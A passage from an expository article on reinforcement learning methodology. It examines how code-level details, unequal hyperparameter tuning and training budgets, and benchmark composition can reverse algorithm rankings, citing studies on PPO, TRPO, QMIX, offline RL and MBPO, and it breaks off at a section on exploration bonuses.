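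| Version | Optimisations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
| PPO-M | no | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |

In their usual implementations, PPO clearly beats TRPO on all three tasks, by 806 to 586 on Humanoid. When TRPO is given the same optimisations as PPO (TRPO+), the ranking on Humanoid reverses, with TRPO+ ahead by 1,030 to 806. On Hopper, PPO's lead shrinks from 470 points to 47, and it is no longer clear which algorithm is better. On Walker2d, PPO stays clearly ahead, but its lead falls from 501 points to 242.

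Engstrom and colleagues summarised the table with two measures. *Average algorithmic improvement* (AAI) is the larger of the two effects of switching algorithm, and *average code-level improvement* (ACLI) is the larger of the two effects of adding the optimisations. On Humanoid:

AAI = max(|PPO − TRPO+|, |PPO-M − TRPO|) = max(224, 88) = 224

ACLI = max(|PPO − PPO-M|, |TRPO+ − TRPO|) = max(132, 444) = 444

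The corresponding figures for the algorithm and the code are 242 and 557 on Walker2d, and 99 and 421 on Hopper (the rounded averages give 423 instead of 421). Both measures are called averages but are maxima. True averages are 156 for the algorithm and 288 for the code on Humanoid, 149 and 408 on Walker2d, and 73 and 397 on Hopper. By either calculation, the code optimisations mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO on every task.

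Engstrom and colleagues also state that the core algorithm does not seem to affect reward significantly when the optimisations are held fixed, but this is inconsistent with their own results. On Humanoid, the intervals for PPO and TRPO+ are far apart, as are those for PPO-M and TRPO. Switching from PPO to TRPO+ there adds 224 points, more than the 132 that PPO gains from its optimisations. PPO and TRPO+ also differ clearly on Walker2d.

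Because AAI uses absolute values, it also hides which algorithm is ahead. On Humanoid, PPO's update does better than TRPO's without the optimisations but worse with them, so the ranking on that task depends on the rest of the code.

TRPO+ was tuned more than PPO. PPO used the set of optimisations from Baselines, while the team searched for the best set for TRPO+ and also let its KL limit change during training. This extra tuning may explain some of TRPO+'s 1,030 points, but probably not its whole lead, because a version of PPO without clipping was tuned with a similar search and scored only 831 on Humanoid.

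This clip-free version also tests whether clipping explains PPO's success. Its interval overlaps with full PPO's on Hopper and Humanoid but not on Walker2d, where it scored 2,867 against 3,292. Clipping therefore seems to help on one of the three tasks. Later accounts have simplified these results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that PPO without clipping is indistinguishable from the full algorithm, which is wrong for Walker2d, and that TRPO with the additions matches PPO, which is wrong for Humanoid.

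### Larger searches through the details

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built more than 50 implementation choices into a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture, and sampled random combinations within one group at a time while keeping the rest near PPO's defaults. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 20 random settings.

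Papers rarely mention the scale of the initial weights in the policy network's last layer, but making these weights smaller raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, one of the largest effects. The method for drawing the initial weights otherwise made little difference. The benefit that Engstrom and colleagues found from orthogonal initialization with layer scaling may therefore come mostly from the scaling.

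Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that clipping the value loss hurt performance at every threshold they tried. An undocumented addition can evidently make an algorithm worse, and a later team that copies the official code exactly will reproduce the problem.

Their results support the core of PPO more than Engstrom and colleagues' do. They tested six policy objectives in the same program, and PPO's did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. When they chose the best settings specific to each objective, PPO's still led on Humanoid and Ant, the two hardest tasks. But TRPO was not among the six, and the shared settings were close to PPO's defaults, which may have favoured PPO.

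*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examined 20 implementation choices in three offline algorithms. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, the original versions had total scores of 698.5 for CQL, 692.4 for IQL and 525.2 for CRR. Better choices raised CQL to 731.9 and CRR to 702.3. IQL did not improve because its official settings were already the best tried. CRR thus moved from third to second place, and Kendall's tau between the old and new orders is 0.33.

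CRR's new lead over IQL is only about one point per dataset, with three runs each, so the two are better described as tied. The jump from 525 to 702 is much larger, but some of it may come from changes that don't count as code details. One of the most important changes was *double Q-learning*, which trains two estimates of an action's value and uses the lower one. TD3's developers had presented this as a main idea of their algorithm.

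Kang and colleagues also failed to reproduce CQL's published results on six maze datasets. They followed the official code and searched the hyperparameters carefully, but their total was 89.0 against a published 303.6. CQL would rank second of the nine methods in their table with the published score, but it falls below behaviour cloning, which scored 98.5, with the reproduced one. They did not identify the cause, so either version could be at fault.

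Using the same implementation details for every algorithm can still favour some of them. Kang and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards lowered CRR's score by 8% and CQL's by 8.7%, while IQL's score fell by 17.2% without rescaling, so either shared setting would put at least one algorithm at a disadvantage.

Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to identify which implementation details transfer between algorithms. They derived SAC and two related algorithms, MPO and AWR, from one mathematical objective and treated the remaining differences as implementation details. Much of SAC's performance came from double Q-learning and a tanh function that keeps its actions within bounds, but neither transferred well to MPO and AWR. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals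 inside a network, and an activation function called ELU were critical for MPO and also improved SAC.

### Gaps between current implementations

Large differences remain between popular code libraries, though they have matured since 2017. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares five PPO implementations with matched hyperparameters, each run five times on each of 56 Atari games. Half of all runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human reference score, compared with fewer than 15% of runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their problem to a misleading code example in their repository.

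The three stronger implementations were about equal overall, but their average scores differed significantly on nine games. About three such differences would appear by chance in 56 tests at the 5% level, but several of these were far too large to be due to chance. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two under 1 million, because Baselines let episodes run past the 108,000 frames at which the others stopped. With the same limit, Baselines scored 848,000 on Atlantis, and the differences on three of the nine games were no longer significant. Developers later found two more inconsistencies, in time limit handling and value clipping, that could explain the other six.

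Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated implementations as interchangeable. They repeated three experiments from one of these papers, in which Islam and colleagues had recommended hyperparameters for DDPG on HalfCheetah. Using Stable Baselines3 instead of the original code, they confirmed the best batch size. The recommended network only tied with a smaller one, and the recommended reward scale tied with both alternatives. Hundal and colleagues call these two results "flipped", but neither is a reversal, and both concern settings of one algorithm, not a ranking of several algorithms.

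*RLDISCOVER*, a more recent paper, started its search for better algorithms from two sets of SAC implementations, its own and open-source ones. On HalfCheetah, its own version scored 5,094 ± 209 and CleanRL's open-source version scored 11,002 ± 92 (mean ± standard deviation over three runs). Across nine movement tasks, the two sets differed by an average of 23.4% of the open-source score, and the open-source version scored higher on seven.

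Both sets implement SAC, and the team states that it ran them with identical network sizes and hyperparameters. However, it lists layer normalisation for its own version without saying whether the open-source ones have it. That may be one difference between the programs, though Furuta and colleagues' results suggest that layer normalisation should have helped the weaker version. The cause of the gap is unknown.

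The gap greatly affects how good the evolved algorithms look. On HalfCheetah, the team's search improved its own SAC's score by 78%, to 9,054, which is still well below the score of CleanRL's unmodified version. When the search started from CleanRL's version, the gain was 0.6%. Across the nine tasks, the median gain was 20% over the team's own code and 2.6% over CleanRL's. The team reported both comparisons. If it had reported only the first, the improvement would have looked much larger, and readers could not have told from the table that the baseline was weak.

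Some researchers now avoid part of the problem by running every method from one codebase. *ANO* (2026), which proposes a successor to PPO, compares five algorithms, including PPO and TRPO, using the same networks, data handling and advantage estimates. This removes accidental differences, but the shared choices can still suit one method better than another.

### Whether the details are part of the algorithm

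One objection is that PPO without its additions (PPO-M) is a different algorithm, so its poor scores do not count against PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

Engstrom and colleagues found that code-level optimisations changed how PPO limits its updates, which is supposed to be the algorithm's central idea. At the start of each update, the new and old policies are identical, so the ratio of their action probabilities, ρ, is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. If a large step takes ρ past the limit, clipping will not pull it back, and in their runs ρ regularly exceeded 1 + ε. The KL divergence between the policies did stay small, but with the optimisations it peaked halfway through training and then fell, while without them it kept rising.

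If the details count as part of the algorithm, the claim that the Baselines PPO program beats a standard TRPO program on these three tasks still holds, and someone who only wants a working program can rely on it. But the claim that PPO wins *because of* clipping fails, since the advantage then comes from the whole program. Most papers make this kind of claim about why a method works, because they propose an idea for others to build on.

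The objection is also weaker for details that transfer easily. Layer normalisation improves both MPO and SAC, so a comparison that uses it in only one of them partly measures the effect of layer normalisation. The objection does not apply to plain errors, such as a misleading example in a library's documentation.

If the implementation is part of the algorithm, many published baselines also become less useful. The DDPG implementations in rllab and Baselines would be different algorithms, so beating one would not show that a new method beats the other.

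## Unequal tuning and training budgets

Even when every algorithm runs from the same codebase, researchers still have to choose the learning rate, the network size and other hyperparameters. They have stronger reasons to search for settings that suit their own method than for settings that suit a rival's. An algorithm's *tuning budget* is the number of hyperparameter settings that researchers try before they report its score. Its *training budget* is the amount of data or computing used in each run. If either budget is unequal, part of the measured gap between algorithms reflects the difference in budgets rather than the algorithms themselves.

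### The budget curve

A *budget curve* plots the expected best score after n random trials. Suppose a team has tried N settings and sorted their scores from v₁ (lowest) to v_N (highest). If someone draws n of those settings at random, the expected best score is

B(n) = Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed over i from n to N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score vᵢ is the best in the draw when the other n − 1 settings all come from the i − 1 settings below it. The calculation requires no new training, only the scores from the original search, which few papers publish.

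The ranking of two algorithms can change with the number of tuning trials each one gets. Suppose half of algorithm A's settings score 60 and the other half 70, while a fifth of algorithm B's settings score 100 and the rest 30. After n independent trials, the expected best scores are 70 − 10 × 0.5ⁿ for A and 100 − 70 × 0.8ⁿ for B, so A ranks higher with up to three trials each and B ranks higher with four or more.

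| Trials | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 | 70.0 | 99.2 |

A leads with up to three trials, and B leads with four or more. An unequal search can also distort a comparison. In the table, B's expected score is 99.2 if one team gives it 20 trials and 64.2 if another gives it three, a difference of 35 points for the same algorithm.

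In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) found crossing curves in real data. They used another team's published scores for seven offline algorithms on Hopper to calculate the expected best return for different numbers of settings. Five of the seven appear below. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that the dataset lacks, and PLAS, CRR and BREMEN are other offline methods.

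| Algorithm | 1 setting | 3 settings | 8 settings | All settings | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 15 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

CQL is far ahead on the best score from all settings, the only score a paper would normally report, but it had ten times as many settings as behaviour cloning. With three settings each, behaviour cloning leads by 107 points. Its 21-point lead with one setting is weak evidence, because that figure averages only three settings. Among all seven algorithms, three of the 21 pairs change order between one setting and all settings, so Kendall's tau is 0.71.

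The tuning budget at which one algorithm overtakes another differs between tasks. On Walker2d, CQL leads PLAS only until nine or ten settings have been tried for each. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own equal searches for CQL, behaviour cloning and a third algorithm on simulated energy management, finance and industrial control. Behaviour cloning was again competitive when the budget was small.

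### QMIX against its successors

QMIX merges its agents' value estimates into a team estimate that never falls when one agent's estimate rises. This rule lets each agent pick its own best action without contradicting the team's best plan. But it prevents QMIX from representing some games, such as one in which two robots gain 12 points if both attack and lose 12 if only one does. Several successors, including QPLEX and WQMIX, relax the rule, and their developers reported higher scores than QMIX in the StarCraft battles.

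Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the code for QMIX's successors also differed from QMIX's own in ways unrelated to the rule. They therefore ran the same grid search for each algorithm, covering the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, size of the store of past experience, number of steps over which exploration declines, and weight on later rewards. The listed values allow 576 combinations. Hu and colleagues searched on two maps, chose one general set of values per algorithm, and tested it on nine of the harder StarCraft maps and a predator-prey game.

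QMIX now came first with an average of 94.9%, ahead of Qatten (92.7%), QPLEX (92.5%) and WQMIX (90.5%). Even VDN, an older method that simply adds up the agents' values, beat WQMIX with 91.2%. Most of these averages include the predator-prey game. On the nine StarCraft maps alone, QMIX averaged 94.3% and QPLEX 91.9%.

QMIX led QPLEX by 4 to 7 points on four maps and tied with it on the other five. Each figure is a median of only five runs, too few to establish gaps of that size. There is good evidence that the successors' published advantage disappears under equal tuning, but weaker evidence that QMIX is better.

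The comparison was also unequal in some respects. Hu and colleagues wanted networks of roughly similar size, so they cut QPLEX's merging network from 476,000 parameters to 152,000, while QMIX kept its 41,000. LICA drops the rule entirely, and they cut one of its networks from almost 30 million parameters to 389,000. LICA then averaged only 29.2%, which may reflect the smaller network more than the algorithm.

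Tuning QMIX made a much larger difference than choosing among these value-based methods. When Hu and colleagues tuned it separately for each map, its win rate rose from 0% to 100% on the map called corridor and from 3% to 93% on another difficult map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On corridor, switching the optimiser from RMSProp to Adam had a very large effect, much as it did for DQN. QMIX also reached 100% there with the general settings, so it needed better settings than its usual ones but not ones specific to that map. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, it reached 75% with the general settings, and separate tuning, which included a larger network, added 18 percentage points.

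Hu and colleagues also removed the rule from two other algorithms that can work without it. Both learned less efficiently on the tested maps, which casts doubt on the successors' explanation for their gains.

### Ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets

Omi and colleagues ran the largest study of tuning in this area, training 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets come from Atari and half from tasks with continuous actions, such as walking, robot manipulation and maze navigation. Five algorithms ran on both halves and five only on the continuous tasks. Most algorithms got about 200 settings per dataset, and the whole project took nearly a million GPU-hours. The search combined random settings with a method that favours regions where earlier settings did well. The team scored each policy by testing its final version over 100 episodes.

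To see what tuning changes, Omi and colleagues also ran the original authors' code with recommended settings. Where a dataset had none, they used the settings for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets with both tuned and untuned results, BCQ ranked above IQL before tuning and below it afterwards, by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. BCQ considers only actions close to the recorded ones, while IQL learns values without evaluating actions absent from the data.

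This is a real reversal, but tuning may not be its only cause, because the untuned results came from the original programs and the tuned results from a different code library. Omi and colleagues compared the two implementations of CQL and found similar performance, so the change of code is less likely to have affected CQL's results, but it could still have affected those of BCQ and IQL.

They also measured how quickly a smaller search approaches the results of the full one. On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. Agreement with the final ranking rose more slowly, and the order was still changing after the scores had begun to level off. This is plausible because the strongest algorithms often have similar scores, so a small late gain can move one past another. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials,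 while the best scores kept rising.

Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. That seems right for finding a good policy but optimistic for ranking algorithms on continuous tasks. These curves also cannot show whether the order would keep changing after 200 trials, because they measure agreement with the full 200-trial search and so must reach 1 at the end.

In 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across repeated runs of one setting with different seeds. After the team removed outlier settings, the figure was 83%. Extra runs of a badly chosen setting therefore do not reduce the larger source of uncertainty, which is the choice of hyperparameters.

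However, the 92% depends on how wide the search was. Most of the learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, a thousandfold difference, and so wide a search includes many settings an experienced researcher would never use. Among the best quarter of settings, results varied about as much across settings as across seeds. Comparing two well-tuned algorithms still takes many runs, as it does whenever the gap is small.

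### Equal data or equal updates

Researchers can also give algorithms equal amounts of one resource but very unequal amounts of another. The main resources in reinforcement learning are data from the environment and gradient updates, which are small adjustments to the network's weights.

SimPLe, an algorithm from 2019, learns a model of an Atari game and trains its policy mostly inside that model. Its developers reported that it learned far more than Rainbow from about two hours of play. But Rainbow's usual settings suit 200 million frames of training. In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides adjusted Rainbow for little data by updating its network after every step instead of every fourth, and counting rewards over 20 steps instead of three. Kielak (2020), in *Do Recent Advancements in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Really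 Improve Data Efficiency?*, got a similar result mainly by updating more often. Agarwal and colleagues later trained these two versions, DER and OTR, 100 times each.

Both versions overtook SimPLe on the usual measure, the median score over 26 games as a percentage of the human reference. DER scored 16.1% and OTR 20.4%, against 14.4% for SimPLe. But SimPLe stayed well ahead on the mean, with 44.3% against 28.5% for DER and 26.4% for OTR. The reruns therefore removed the evidence that SimPLe was more data-efficient in general, but they did not show that the adjusted Rainbow was better on every measure.

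Seven years later, the ranking of two algorithms on routing problems reversed when the researchers gave both the same number of updates instead of the same amount of data. Sepúlveda and Ruz (2026), in *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, trained networks to find short tours through 100 cities and short delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity. They compared GRPO, an algorithm from language-model training, with POMO, an established method for routing. Both generate four solutions per problem and reward those that beat the group's average. GRPO makes about eight updates from each batch of solutions, while POMO makes one.

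| Algorithm | Passes (epochs) | Gradient updates | Problems seen | Tour cost | Delivery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100 | 312,000 | 10 million | 8.20 | 16.78 |
| POMO | 100 | 39,000 | 10 million | 8.48 | 16.91 |
| POMO | 800 | 312,000 | 80 million | 8.07 | 16.51 |

GRPO does better when both algorithms train on the same number of problems, but POMO does better by about 1.6% when both make the same number of updates. Each configuration was run only twice, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. REINFORCE, an older algorithm in the same study, also did worse than GRPO on the delivery problem after 100 epochs but better after 800, when its cost was 16.59 (lower is better).

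Which comparison is fairer depends on how hard the training problems are to obtain. In the comparison with equal updates, POMO trained on eight times as many problems. Random routing problems take little computation to generate, so POMO's need for more of them hardly matters here. If each problem came from a slow simulator or a real delivery company, the first comparison would be more useful.

Sepúlveda and Ruz also compared the algorithms at the lower number of updates, using GRPO's result after 12 epochs. POMO won easily, with a tour length of 8.48 against GRPO's 11.00. This comparison puts GRPO at a disadvantage because the result comes from a longer run, in which GRPO was still using extra randomness to explore and was scheduled to keep reducing it until epoch 30.

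### Fully tuned or barely tuned

A ranking after 200 trials indicates which algorithm has the highest ceiling, while a ranking after one or two trials indicates which is most likely to work for somebody who cannot run a search. The Hopper results show that these can be different algorithms.

Sometimes the same algorithm leads at every tuning budget. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) compared SAC with six variants that estimate the value of actions differently. The study sampled about 64 settings per algorithm on each of 14 tasks, for roughly 27,000 runs in total, including runs of PPO and one other algorithm. Its budget curves plot the expected score of the best single setting for a whole group of tasks. On the seven continuous tasks, the variant SAC-λ-R, which learns from multi-step stretches of stored experience, leads at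 every budget. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, the curves of SAC and most of its variants overlap almost completely, so there is no clear winner even after tuning.

The result for continuous tasks is more convincing because Kleuker and colleagues centred the search on settings they had already tuned for SAC, which should have helped SAC against its variants. But the result applies only to that search space, and they note that moving its centre could reorder the methods.

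The same study measured how well settings transfer between tasks. On the continuous tasks, SAC-λ-R kept about 75% of its best performance when it used the settings that had worked best on the other tasks, while PPO kept less than half. A ranking based only on scores from settings tuned separately for each task would not show that difference.

A common objection to studies like the one by Omi and colleagues is that nobody could tune this way in practice. The objection is especially strong for offline learning, which is meant to avoid trial and error in the real environment. Testing 200 settings for 100 episodes each takes about 20,000 episodes per algorithm on every dataset. Anyone who could run that many episodes on a real robot could probably use ordinary reinforcement learning instead.

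Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that choosing new hyperparameter ranges for each dataset amounts to proposing a different method for each one. They define an offline method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for every hyperparameter, and they measure the tuning budget in test episodes. Their procedure simulates a search:

1. Train a set of policies, 20 in their experiments, with settings drawn at random from the fixed ranges.
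2. Test each policy in many episodes and store the returns.
3. Draw eight of the policies and let a simple selection rule decide which one to test next, revealing one stored return at a time.
4. After each test, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat the search many times, 500 in their experiments, and average the results.

Counting episodes is stricter than counting settings, because one lucky episode can make a poor policy look like the best.

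The objection is right that a fully tuned ranking is of limited use to someone with a real robot and one attempt, but that isn't a good reason to leave baselines untuned. If a new method's score comes from a search of 50 settings, its rivals need a comparable search, whether or not such a search is realistic. Fully tuned scores are also useful to researchers who can run many trials in simulation or who want to know which idea has the most potential.

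Reusing settings that worked on other tasks is a practical option between default settings and a full search. For six of their algorithms, Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of settings on each of many tasks, used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter, and tested the result on 25 held-out tasks. The interquartile mean score was 0.47 with a code library's default settings, 0.70 with the transferred settings and 0.93 with full tuning. The transferred settings thus gave half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task. These scores pool all six algorithms, so they do not show whether the algorithms would rank the same with transferred settings as with full tuning.

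Some developers have begun to publish budget curves for their own methods. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied Jackson and colleagues' procedure to their new algorithm, BGP, on a maze with random teleports. Its expected success rate was 65% after one test episode, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. They compared the 65% with the tuned scores of three baselines (53%, 42% and 39%) and concluded that even an arbitrary setting of BGP beats carefully tuned baselines.

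That is true on average, but the 95% interval after one episode runs from 12% to 88%, so an arbitrary setting could easily do worse than the best rival. Each rival also has only a single score, not a curve. If the rivals' searches were thorough, their curves should not rise above those scores, so BGP's expected score would be higher at every budget on this task. Bae and colleagues used official results for the rivals where available and otherwise followed the tuning protocol in each rival's paper, so the amount of tuning may well have differed between rivals.

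## The choice of tasks and data

Equal tuning and plenty of runs can establish which of two algorithms scores higher on a particular set of tasks, but another set may give a different order. *Benchmark composition* means which tasks and datasets a benchmark contains, and how many of each kind. Its effect on rankings is different from luck between runs. If algorithm A is better at walking tasks and algorithm B at mazes, a benchmark of mostly walking tasks will favour A regardless of the number of runs.

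A short calculation separates the two effects. Suppose that researchers draw m tasks at random from a large family, and that the true gap between two algorithms varies from task to task with standard deviation s. If each algorithm gets n runs per task, and runs vary with standard deviation σ, the variance of the measured average gap is

s²/m + 2σ²/(mn)

More runs shrink only the second term. With 12 tasks, five runs, and s and σ both equal to 1, the average gap has a standard deviation of 0.34. Using 100 runs lowers it to 0.29, while keeping five runs and doubling the tasks lowers it to 0.24. The first term matters only for claims about the whole family of tasks.

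Even when one algorithm leads another by a wide margin, their ranking can depend on which games are tested. Rainbow's published median score over 57 Atari games is nearly three times DQN's, but when Castro compared the two on subsets of games, with five runs each, their order changed with the subset. Castro also mentions subsets of five and ten games that another team selected statistically to preserve the order of algorithms on the full benchmark. These subsets save a lot of computing, but a selection that works for past algorithms may not work for a new one with different strengths.

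### Random subsets of one benchmark

Omi and colleagues used their tuned scores for ten offline algorithms to measure how often the choice of datasets changes the winner. Across their 57 continuous-control datasets as a whole, the winner is ACT, which imitates recorded behaviour by predicting several actions at a time. They drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted those in which another algorithm came first by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. This happened in 24.70% of subsets of 10 datasets, 23.80% of subsets of 12, 20.80% of subsets of 15 and 15.45% of subsets of 20. With 25 datasets, the rate was about 10%.

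Benchmarks of 10 or 12 datasets are common. The original paper on DT (decision transformer), which predicts actions from recent history and a target return, used 12 for continuous control. Omi and colleagues searched their 8,000 subsets for favourable ones and found one of 12 datasets on which ACT ranks clearly first, one of 10 on which DT does, and one of 12 on which BCQ does. A researcher who wanted one of these algorithms to win could therefore choose a benchmark of ordinary size on which it ranks first. Choosing datasets at random is less dangerous, but it still leaves a one-in-four chance of a different winner, which is high.

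Near-ties probably account for a good part of these conflicts, though the count doesn't distinguish a lead of 0.001 from a lead of 0.3. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, which make up half of the suite, IQL has the highest interquartile mean and the next seven methods all fall between 1.017 and 1.035. Their 95% intervals extend at least 0.026 either way, so the winner on a subset made up mostly of MuJoCo datasets is close to arbitrary. The gap between ACT and IQL is much larger on the mazes for a four-legged robot (AntMaze), where ACT scores 0.88 and IQL 0.57.

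For each dataset, the same study also shortlisted the three algorithms with the best average scores on all other kinds of environment. The shortlist left out the dataset's winner 53% of the time, but the best algorithm on it fell short of the winner by only 0.091 on average, on a scale where 1 is the score of whoever generated the data. So a change of winner often makes little difference to the score, at least for someone who can try three algorithms.

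The experiment also treats the full suite's ranking as correct. Every subset is part of the suite it is compared with, so the conflict rate has to fall as subsets grow, and would reach zero at all 57 datasets even if the suite were unrepresentative. A subset of 25 already contains 44% of the suite, so an independent benchmark of 25 new datasets would presumably disagree with the full suite more than 10% of the time. The percentages measure disagreement with this collection, in which half of the datasets come from MuJoCo because those were available.

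However, the counting rule doesn't treat a subset as a conflict when DT leads by one measure and ACT by the other, so the percentages understate how often ACT fails to win outright.

### Who or what generated the data

Offline benchmarks can differ in their recorded data as well as their tasks. Omi and colleagues sorted the 57 datasets by source (people, scripted controllers, trained agents, a planner combined with a trained agent, and clones of earlier behaviour) and ranked the algorithms separately for each. Averaged over the ten pairs of sources, Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.16 when algorithms were ranked by optimality gap and 0.17 when they were ranked by interquartile mean. Some pairs had slightly negative values.

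Noise in the scores can't explain most of the differences between rankings. When the team reran the algorithms on continuous-control datasets with different seeds, the new and old rankings had a tau of 0.94 by the interquartile mean and 0.83 by the optimality gap.

The small number of datasets in each source explains much more of the disagreement. Four of the five sources have only four to eight datasets each, and rankings from random groups of the same sizes agree with a Kendall's tau of only about 0.26. About 37% of algorithm pairs swap order between two random groups, compared with about 42% between two sources. Omi and colleagues are right to conclude that rankings transfer unusually poorly across sources, but most of the disagreement would occur with any small groups of datasets.

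The comparison also can't separate the source of the data from the task, because the two overlap almost completely.

| Task collection | Datasets | Source of the recordings | Highest interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (mostly walking and running) | 28 | trained agents | IQL |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 12 | people, trained agents, clones | DT |
| PointMaze (moving a point through a maze) | 8 | scripted controller | BCQ |
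| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | planner with trained agent | ACT |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 3 | people | ACT |

All the scripted data comes from PointMaze, so BCQ's lead on scripted data and its lead on PointMaze are the same result.

Adroit is the exception, since it has several kinds of recording for each task. In one task, a robot hand has to unlatch and open a door. With 25 demonstrations by people, ACT scores 0.52 and DT 0.04. With the "cloned" dataset, about half of which comes from a network trained to copy both people and an expert agent, DT scores 1.23 and ACT 0.06. With recordings of the expert agent alone, both score about 1.04. The intervals around these scores are at most 0.07 either way, much smaller than the gaps between ACT and DT on the first two datasets. This is only one task, but it shows that the source of the data can reverse a ranking by itself.

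Changing the type of task can have an even larger effect. BCQ leads on PointMaze but comes last of five algorithms on Atari, with an interquartile mean of 0.05. Behaviour cloning trained only on the better recordings comes first on Atari, with 0.99.

### Two versions of the same task

Benchmarks often contain tasks that share a name but differ in the details. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared the versions of Hopper in the OpenAI Gym collection and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the MuJoCo simulator and reward a one-legged robot for hopping forward. The DeepMind version has an extra joint in the torso and keeps the reward at each step between 0 and 1. It also lets an episode continue after the robot falls over, while the Gym version ends it.

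The team trained SAC and two *model-based* algorithms, MBPO and ALM, 30 times each. A model-based algorithm learns to predict how the environment responds and trains partly on its own predictions. On Gym's Hopper, MBPO and ALM matched or outperformed SAC, much as their developers had reported. On DeepMind's Hopper, SAC learned with difficulty, and MBPO and ALM earned essentially no reward. With 30 runs each, bad luck is very unlikely to explain these failures.

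To test whether the rule about falling was responsible, Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the rule may explain some of MBPO's failure but not ALM's. The team kept hyperparameters from the original Gym experiments, which could have put MBPO and ALM at a disadvantage, though moderate tuning did not fix the failures. TD-MPC2, a more recent model-based algorithm, does well on this task.

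*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) extended the comparison from one robot to six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six runs per task. MBPO is SAC with added training on predicted data, so the two are easy to compare. With identical hyperparameters, MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of the DeepMind tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned all six.

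Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried several remedies for MBPO's failures. Tuning the prediction model on two tasks made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy. They then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no prediction errors. MBPO began to learn where it had failed before, but on four of six tasks it still did not reliably learn faster than SAC. Periodically resetting parts of the networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but it helped SAC too, and SAC with resets stayed ahead on most of them.

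None of this overturns the original ranking. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced MBPO, compared it with SAC and other algorithms on Gym-style MuJoCo tasks, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil reproduced its advantage on such tasks with new code. But the assumption that the advantage extends to similar tasks does not hold. Nobody had tested this assumption widely, although the paper had about 1,000 citations by late 2024. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that ran MBPO on the DeepMind suite. They estimate that their main DeepMind comparison would have taken over 100 days on one graphics processor with the original code, and about four days with theirs.

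Even a single Atari game comes in several versions. Castro points out that CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue until the game is over. Switching this option changed DQN's scores considerably.

### Exploration bonuses and Montezuma's Revenge

Some research areas have concentrated on one task. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so an agent that explores by occasionally pressing random buttons learns almost nothing. Researchers therefore add an *exploration bonus*, an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

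training reward = game reward + β × bonus

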